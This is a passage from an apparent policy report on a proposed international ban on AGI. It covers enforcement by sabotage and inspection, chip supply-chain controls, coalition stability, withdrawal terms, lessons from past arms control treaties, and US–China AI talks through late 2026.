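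A treaty could also set rules for data centres. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want them built in remote places, away from military bases and essential services, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war. If the parties also agreed not to bury or fortify AI data centres, a violator that wanted to protect its own would have to break that rule early and visibly. But this would leave data centres more exposed to terrorists and enemies, which some governments would refuse to accept. They might find it easier to agree on kill switches, since data centres could then keep their strong walls and good cybersecurity.

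Responding in small steps can reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a limited early response shows the other side that it has crossed a line and gives it a chance to back down. The draft treaty gives the violator a further reason to back down, because attacks have to stop once inspectors confirm that it has ended the project or given up its chips. But this could also encourage cheating, since a state might start a project and plan to give it up only if caught. The parties could prevent this by ending the attacks immediately but keeping some sanctions and stricter inspections for several years.

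Complaints, inspections, sanctions and sabotage all take time. If a project needs 18 months, the other parties can try all of them before they consider missiles. If it needs 29 days and they find it halfway through, they have about two weeks, and the complaint and inspection could use up half of that. If a state expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips, only a kill switch or an immediate attack would be fast enough to stop it. Measures that lengthen the breakout time therefore also make a peaceful response more likely.

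States could also make themselves less afraid of losing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, but its aim is to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress, so it is not a plan for a ban.

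Under a ban, a country that protected its nuclear forces and power grid against AI-assisted attack could survive a rival's temporary lead, so it would have less reason to bomb a suspicious building before checking what was inside. Stronger defences around its AI data centres would also ease its fears, but they would protect any forbidden project inside from other countries.

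## Countries that stay out and members that leave

A country that never signs a ban on AGI breaks no promise by developing it. If only some countries join, the cautious ones slow down while the others continue, so the least careful developers could take the lead. Governments can foresee this, so even those that fear superintelligence may not want to sign first.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the agreement by Scher and colleagues, explains in an essay that countries outside a ban can weaken it without building a superintelligence themselves. Only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people can do the most advanced AI research, so even a handful who moved abroad could speed up a foreign programme. Companies outside the ban would avoid the cost of complying with it and could take customers from companies inside. These researchers and companies would then lobby against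 joining, because they would want to keep their profits and no court could make them pay for a disaster that killed everyone.

Members would also have to watch the outsiders. This would be hardest at the beginning, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the work, and especially for small countries with little intelligence capacity. A member might even cheat by secretly moving forbidden research to a laboratory in an outside country. Commercial pressure on members would probably grow with time. In the first year, a member's companies could still sell models about as good as anyone's, but after five years they might be selling badly outdated ones.

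### When a coalition is stable

No world government exists to force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. Economists have studied this problem mostly for pollution. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, explain the usual test of a coalition's stability. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In the early models, typically only two or three countries join.

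For example, suppose there are ten identical countries. Each one that holds back loses 2.5 units of benefit and gives all ten, including itself, 1 unit each in added safety.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

If all ten join, each gets 7.5, but a country that left would get 9, because the other nine would still be protecting it. Members have the same reason to leave until only three remain. If one of those three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop too and everyone would get 0. Each of the three gets more than that by staying, so none leaves. An outsider would get 1.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so none joins. The coalition is therefore stable at three, although every country would be better off if all ten joined.

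Outsiders in this example are always 1.5 better off than they would be if they joined a coalition of three or more, so a penalty above 1.5 on every outsider would bring everyone in. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reached a similar result for climate policy. Without sanctions, only coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable, but small trade penalties on outsiders can create a large coalition that cuts emissions a lot. According to *Earth stewardship*, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded partly by threatening to restrict trade with outsiders.

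If any superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban on it resembles the eradication of smallpox more than limits on pollution. The climate depends on the total of every country's emissions. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* contrasts it with the campaign against smallpox, which any one country could have ruined. Each country gained by taking part in that campaign as long as all the others did. Suppose each of the ten countries gives up 2.5 by holding back, and gets 10 if all of them hold back and 0 if even one does not. Full membership is now stable without penalties, since a country that left would go from a net 7.5 to 0. But a single holdout would leave the other nine giving up 2.5 each with no benefit.

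The comparison with smallpox holds only for governments that expect superintelligence to end in disaster. No country hoped to get rich from its own smallpox outbreaks, but a country that thinks it can control a superintelligence may hope to build one while the others hold back. A coalition that cannot persuade such a country would have to deny it the means to build one.

### MIRI's plan for outsiders

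MIRI's team wants to make membership worthwhile. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters, under supervision, for permitted kinds of AI. Poorer members would get technical help, and the richest would bear much of the early cost of monitoring. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed by outsiders, so that careless companies could not undercut careful ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the European Union already bars AI systems that break its rules from its market.

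The plan mainly penalises countries outside the treaty by denying them chips. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, only members may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would not sell outsiders chips or the machines for making them, and inspectors in members' data centres would check that outsiders were not renting chips there. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chips that outsiders already have to wear out or become obsolete. Wear would help the coalition more than obsolescence would, because an obsolete chip can still train a forbidden model.

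The rules on research would bar members and their citizens from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the coalition to continue this work would risk arrest, and members would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, so outside countries would have to offer more to hire them. These rules would probably influence people who hoped to return home or travel freely, but they would do little to deter someone content to stay in a country that refused to extradite them.

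If all this failed, the coalition could turn to sanctions, sabotage and, in extreme cases, force. The team concludes that the ban could still hold without every country, provided that those with large numbers of advanced chips are in it.

### Who controls the chips

The coalition's leverage comes from the narrow supply chain that runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants, and ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on silicon. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. This memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

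Taiwan's diplomatic position complicates any treaty that depends on TSMC. The notes to the draft treaty suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors in under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

China is trying to replace every step of this chain. Huawei already designs AI chips, but Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines. They print fine patterns in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*. In July 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own advanced type of DUV machine. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts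 Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, and reports that a Chinese EUV prototype had not yet made any chips.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a prototype of the light source for an EUV machine. Its low-power version produces a little over 15 watts, while ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. The company expects to start mass-producing the source in another three to five years. A complete ASML machine also contains hundreds of thousands of other parts from more than 800 suppliers. China may therefore lack EUV machines in useful numbers until the 2030s.

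China is doing better with other chipmaking equipment. Soha cites a Bernstein Research estimate that domestic suppliers have 28% of the Chinese market in 2026 and could have 52% by 2028. Huawei is also looking for ways to manage without the finest lithography. According to a Russian report, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), it hopes to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2031 by rearranging circuits and shortening the connections between them.

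A coalition that cuts off an outsider's access to chipmaking equipment weakens its own leverage, because it gives the outsider an incentive to develop alternatives. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese customers have little incentive to do this as long as they can buy his company's products, VietTimes reports. Most countries that were cut off could still do little to develop alternatives, because they would be starting decades behind China.

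Chip controls also can't take back models that developers have already released. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An outsider with 1,000 H100s would need almost five months to do that much computing. Outsiders can run the model on far fewer chips than its training required, which makes supervised access to AI a less attractive reward for joining. But if AGI took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the downloaded model would account for only about 1% of the computing, and an outsider would still need chips for the rest. Members could preserve this gap by forbidding the release of more capable models, as long as no outsider released one.

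### If China or the United States stays out

MIRI's plan would be strong against a small country but much weaker if China stayed out. Stopping new deliveries of AI chips would only slow China's progress, since it already has more than a million of them. An import ban would hurt Chinese AI companies abroad but leave them their enormous home market. The United States would be giving up its lead over a country six or seven months behind, and would probably leave the agreement before that lead disappeared.

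If the United States stayed out, the coalition would lack most of the chip designers, one of the three main memory makers and the largest national stock of AI chips. In principle, the remaining members could stop TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory companies from supplying the United States. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American military support, and Washington could press them one at a time, offering good terms to whichever gave in first. Smaller powers that tried to start a ban without either superpower would have to fear superintelligence enough to resist that pressure together.

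The plan therefore depends on an agreement between the United States and China. If both joined, members would control every step of the supply chain, including the Chinese alternatives, and Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all other countries would follow. Because China's chip industry is growing, Beijing would have to stop its manufacturers from selling to countries outside the agreement. It could also leave the agreement more easily later, since it could make its own chips.

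### Making membership worth more than cheating

A leading state may want something in return for giving up its lead, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions. In the earlier worked example, a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe −4 and joint restraint 0.5 to each side. Suppose the leader would win four out of five races that did not end in catastrophe. If racing carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the leader could expect 0.32 from it and would prefer the agreement. At a 5% risk, it could expect 0.56 and would refuse. The laggard could expect slightly less than 0 from that race, so it could give the leader 0.1 of its own 0.5, for example through trade, and both would still do better than by racing.

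States with no advanced AI industry have less to give up and may be easier to attract. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals to share AI technology and resources with them, and reports a suggestion that leading states might also favor sharing as a way to win customers abroad. Shared benefits deter cheating only if a member that cheats would lose them. A member that receives a medical model can keep using it after breaking the rules, but its access to a supervised computing cluster can be cut off the same day. Neither benefit would do much to restrain a government that expected AGI to give it dominance over other states.

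A joint international project would offer members a share in advanced AI itself. The same review lists several versions, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium. Finke points out that if one project replaced the competing ones, its managers could slow down for safety without fearing that a rival would overtake them. The project could also employ researchers who might otherwise go to an outsider. Members would know that they would lose their share if they left.

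But a project that developed the most advanced AI would keep the forbidden capability within reach. Its staff would learn the methods, and the host country could seize the building. A spy who copied a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would save a violator with 10,000 H100s about four years of computing. The project would shorten the breakout time that the rest of the ban is meant to lengthen. Finke adds that the project might become much more powerful than any single member, which gives governments a reason not to create it.

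Scher and colleagues leave such a project until the end, as one possible condition for lifting the halt. Waiting avoids most of the danger while the ban is in force but postpones the reward, potentially for decades. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety and on permitted applications could start at once. It would be a weaker incentive, although members might find it easier to trust.

### Leaving the agreement

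In the ten-country example, a member gains by leaving because it expects the others to carry on. If its departure would destroy the agreement, it would get 7.5 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it should stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe work on "farsighted" countries, which take into account that one departure may cause others. Under a ban on AGI, the departure of a small country might change little, but if the United States or China left, the other would almost certainly follow. Each could therefore expect a race if it left, which is a strong reason to stay unless it expects to win.

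A coalition can also punish a member for leaving by reducing its own efforts. In pollution agreements, the remaining members cut pollution less when one leaves, which harms both the leaver and themselves, according to *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*. The equivalent for AI would be to raise the compute cap, which would be very dangerous if the members were right about the dangers of superintelligence.

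The draft treaty instead places the burden of withdrawal on the country that leaves. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must transfer its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently unusable. International inspectors would have to certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could still face attack. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges finding no withdrawal clause this demanding in earlier treaties.

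Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can make a larger coalition stable. But a country that knows leaving means losing its chips may be slower to join, or may hide some before joining. Inspectors would also struggle to certify that no copies of a model remained, since its weights fit on a few storage drives.

Finke recommends four months' notice so that a worried member can return to the race, which the draft treaty prevents. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips to rival the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Without the clause, a member might still try to leave if an outsider did catch up, by citing the rule in international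 law that allows withdrawal after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances.

A state that had decided to build AGI would have little reason to spend a year dismantling its own data centres when it could expel the inspectors instead. The notes to the draft treaty suggest guarding against this by placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. The United States and China would then have to trust the host countries with some of their most valuable computers, and the hosts would have to be willing to defy a superpower.

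## What earlier arms control agreements show

Governments have seldom accepted terms as strict as those proposed for an AGI ban, and usually they have not limited their weapons at all. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to stay equally strong with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals rarely do this.

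### When inspections make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why states don't agree to arms control, is incomplete, since an honest state could remove that fear by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. States refuse because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as which bases are poorly defended, and an enemy could use that knowledge in a war. A deal therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but that don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

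Suppose, for illustration, that a state would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 60% chance of catching it each year, but that inspections with more than a 40% chance would reveal how to destroy its forces. No level of inspection could then deter cheating without exposing those forces. If a less revealing method raised the 40% limit to 70%, inspections with a 60% to 70% chance of catching cheating could deter it safely.

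In the model, states can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing of military value except whether a state is complying. But this assumes that a violator can achieve little before the other side reacts, which may be false for AGI, since a state that expelled inspectors might finish a forbidden training run within days.

The same reasoning implies that a total ban, such as a ban on AGI, needs closer monitoring than a limit. A state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains little by hiding one more, but a single hidden bomb could give it great power if no other state had any.

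Iraq is the clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office had also concealed the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to question its staff. But Saddam also had reason to refuse, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

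### Ships and missiles

Large warships were easy to limit because nobody could hide them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A battleship took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the treaty did not need inspections. A navy that secretly started an extra ship would have gained little before its rivals noticed and started their own.

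The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have tracked this. Allied inspectors had done this in Germany after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspections at home would expose how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

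The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships lasted until the mid-1930s. Navies meanwhile built cruisers of about 10,000 tons, the largest the treaty allowed. In 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave, and by the end of 1936 it was free to build what it liked. The only real penalty the other powers could impose was to build more ships themselves.

During the Cold War, satellites made some missiles as easy to count as battleships. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze their missile numbers in 1964, but they agreed on similar limits in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellite surveillance.

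The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because it covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile factory on each side. A sensor at the Soviet factory could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

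Soviet leaders also dropped their objections to inspections after concluding that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. If officials sometimes use security as an excuse, Coe and Vaynman's evidence of what negotiators said may exaggerate how often security concerns prevented a deal.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019, and Russia kept the missile. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned range, which gave the United States another reason to leave. A few extra missiles could not decide the balance of power in Europe during the five years of argument. A secret AGI project might decide the balance of power in much less time.

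### A secret programme under a signed ban

The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to an AGI ban because it forbids a whole class of weapons. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty with inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

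At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which eventually included 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight of these were reserve factories that together could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. This arrangement was much like the mobilisation plans that Schelling expected in a world without nuclear weapons.

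The Soviet Union gained less from cheating than the size of its biological weapons programme suggests. According to Leitenberg, the weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Nobody has fully explained why Soviet leaders put so much effort into these weapons. Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, but Leitenberg doubts that this affected the Soviet decision to pursue them.

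The Soviet Union also kept the details secret for many years. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons* puts the workforce at between 25,000 and 32,000. If each worker had a 0.5% chance of exposing the programme in a given year, the invented figure used earlier for secret AI projects, at least 125 people would have come forward every year. But the director of a major laboratory defected only in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing. Many workers may not have known what their research was for, and those who did had good reason to fear the KGB.

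Western governments had earlier warnings. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after someone removed a clogged air filter and nobody replaced it. Soviet reports attributed 66 deaths to contaminated meat, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Other countries had no right to inspect the plant, so they could suspect a violation but not prove it.

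Even proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not end it quickly. Between May 1990 and July 1991, senior American and British officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but the officers who had run it kept their jobs. Talks about access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and the three main ones were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

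The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still no binding inspection system, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). In April 2026 Medvedev, a senior Russian official, accused the United States and NATO of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documented proof, and no inspectors have the authority to settle the matter. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments were still negotiating over verification in August, with five days of talks left before they had to finish their recommendations for a 2027 conference.

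### The bomb and the states that could build one

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has a better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because American promises to defend Japan, West Germany and other allies also gave them less reason to build their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

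North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test, inspectors found that it had not told the truth about its plutonium. Negotiations froze its plutonium production for much of those 14 years, but other governments were not willing to fight a war to end the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

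A country can also stay in the treaty while keeping much of what it would need for a bomb. Japan has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, all under international inspection. That is enough for about 1,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Other governments tolerate this partly because they trust Japan and partly because inspectors would probably notice if it diverted the plutonium. If Japan did build a bomb, it would still face several countries with larger arsenals. An AI treaty could allow a similar reserve of chips only if its members could respond before the owner finished building a forbidden AI system.

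Iran shows how force and inspection can work against each other. The 2015 agreement on its nuclear programme provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that omission, arguing that visits could have helped the United States choose targets. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

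Iran says normal inspections cannot resume while the United States is threatening to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 441 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that inspectors have been unable to track this stock for about 18 months. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but also left other countries knowing less about the material that worries them most.

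Iran wants the UN to condemn an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, as 刁 and 沙达提 report in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026). On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Церковный's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026), an Iranian legislator said later that month that parliament had registered bills to leave the treaty. Iran has not left, and its government may be using the threat to bargain. But supporters of an AGI ban who want both inspections and a right to bomb violators should expect that right to endanger the inspections.

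### Replacing a useful product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It is a useful comparison because CFCs had commercial value. Manufacturers had substitutes or could develop them, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Every UN member eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances.

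A company that broke the Montreal Protocol's rules on ozone-depleting chemicals could make some money but could not gain power over its neighbours. Large-scale cheating could also be detected from a distance. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Even this quite successful system took about six years to expose the violation, a delay that was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly.

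### Research that scientists gave up

Scientists have sometimes held back without international inspectors. After the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of human babies. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

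Countries give up very little by not cloning humans. A cloned baby would not win a war or support a large industry, and the method was very unreliable at first. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Public disgust and concern for the child also discourage cloning, so this case cannot show how much of the restraint is due to the small benefit. But it gives no reason to expect disapproval alone to stop a government from pursuing a technology it thought would make it dominant.

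The norm against editing the genes of future children is weaker. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nearly all researchers had respected the norm, which supports tsvibt's view that most of them want society to approve of their work. But He Jiankui needed only a small team, and the public learned of the experiment after the girls were born.

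### What AGI has in common with these cases

The following table gives this report's own rough comparison of the technologies.

| Technology | Civilian benefits lost under the ban | Could permitted work hide it? | Could one success be decisive? | Agreed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | None | Hardly | No | Tonnage and gun size |
| Biological weapons | Few, if medical research continues | Easily | Unlikely in the 1970s | Partly depends on purpose |
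| Nuclear weapons | Few, if reactors stay legal | With difficulty | Only in unusual cases | Nuclear material or a test explosion |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None | To some extent | No | Range |
| CFCs | Some, until substitutes arrived | With difficulty | No | Chemical analysis |
| Human cloning | Very few | To some extent | No | Comparison of DNA |
| AGI | Possibly enormous | Possibly, as other AI work | Possibly | None |

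The ban on CFCs is the best precedent for giving up something that companies want to sell. Other chemicals replaced CFCs, and if AGI were banned, narrow AI for medicine or engineering might still provide some of its benefits. But narrow AI would be a much less complete replacement, because a new coolant only had to keep food cold, while people want AGI to do almost any intellectual job.

AGI has both peaceful and harmful uses, like biology, where the same laboratory can develop a vaccine or a weapon. But it is currently closer to nuclear technology in its need for expensive equipment. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on producing material for bombs is easier to check than a ban on assembling them, because reactors and enrichment plants are few and large, whereas a weapon can be assembled in a small workshop. Chips could be the equivalent of nuclear material in an AI treaty, as long as dangerous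 systems need a lot of them.

The most important consideration in judging the historical record is that a single violation of an AGI ban could be decisive. The NPT has survived the arrival of four nuclear powers outside it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted for two decades under the Biological Weapons Convention without destroying the countries that complied. But if any superintelligence would kill everyone, or would let its owner dominate the world, other countries might have no chance to recover from even one violation. Arms control that worked most of the time was good enough for many purposes, but a ban on AGI might need to be more reliable.

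After foreign seismometers detected North Korea's first nuclear test, nobody had to debate whether the country could make a bomb. No comparable event would settle whether a developer had built AGI. If a treaty limits compute rather than AGI itself, its members have to punish states for violations that have not visibly produced anything dangerous.

A ban on AGI may have one advantage over earlier agreements, because governments could fear their own systems as well as their rivals'. The naval powers did not fear their own battleships. The Soviet biological programme is again the closest case, and it is discouraging. It continued for at least a decade after the accident in Sverdlovsk killed 66 Soviet citizens. However, Soviet leaders could treat those deaths as a local disaster, which they could not have done with a danger to the whole country.

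### Two readings of the same record

Supporters of a ban see earlier arms control treaties as evidence that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technologies. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that verified agreements, along with good luck, helped the United States survive the nuclear age and arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* models its organisation on the bodies that oversee nuclear energy and chemical weapons. It also cites a protocol against lasers designed to blind people as an example of governments banning a new weapon early. That protocol bans using and transferring the lasers, but not building or testing them.

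The draft's annotations acknowledge such gaps. Because a single superintelligence could be as harmful as a large nuclear war, the draft goes further than the NPT by obliging members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against development anywhere. The NPT shows that many countries will promise not to build a weapon themselves, but not that they will support attacks on countries that do.

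The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, reads the history very differently, arguing that hostile governments do not give up capabilities they consider essential and that Washington avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiations. The long dispute over Soviet biological weapons supports the claim about Washington. The claim about hostile governments is too sweeping, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, more than twice as many as the United States. A critic could reply that Moscow did not consider those missiles essential, and a government might well consider AGI essential if it were convinced that AGI would decide the future.

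Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, and they expect that checking the difference would expose code and data that governments and companies need to protect. They reject copying the IAEA because nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces, whereas AI is spreading through the whole economy and many kinds of weapons. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

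This objection is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a ban on AGI for everyone. If both civilian and military projects are illegal, inspectors don't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to keep armies from secretly mechanising. That would have been much easier to check, but the economic loss would have been enormous. A ban on AGI involves the same tradeoff, but it would leave existing AI in use, so inspectors would still have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. The cartel would avoid the economic loss, but it would not stop a company from building a civilian AGI that nobody could control.

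Baker and colleagues point out that frightening events can change what governments will accept, citing the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests ten months later, but negotiators did not finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. If governments waited for a comparable AI crisis before negotiating, they might have time for a first agreement but not for the stricter one that a lasting ban would need.

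## What governments and AI companies have accepted so far

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about dangerous incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what it may build. Two leading American companies had paused some of their work for a few weeks, and the head of one had called for the whole industry to slow down. Nobody has tried a ban, but their conduct so far shows which promises rivals will make when no inspector can check compliance.

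Some of the promises between Washington and Beijing appear in official documents, and others only in remarks by American leaders.

| Date | Promise | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House account of a Biden–Xi meeting |
| September 2026 | Talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | White House fact sheet |
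| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | President Trump's press conference |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television interview |

### A failed meeting and a promise about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the talks stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that each side should send technical experts along with its senior officials. They recommend modest talks in which the two sides compare technical practice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls. This would avoid repeating the Geneva dispute, but the talks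 would not cover chips, which a ban would have to control.

Six months after Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither would gain much by breaking its word. It is also nearly impossible to check, because an officer who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, whether or not that is true in practice. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the agreement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were bringing AI deeper into their nuclear systems.

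An earlier promise between the United States and China fared worse because there was more to gain from breaking it. In 2015 the two governments said they would not steal trade secrets through hacking to give their companies a competitive advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. A ban on AGI would resemble the promise about hacking more than the one about nuclear weapons, since a violator might gain a great deal. Intent would also be hard to judge if the ban depended on what developers were trying to build.

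### The September dialogue

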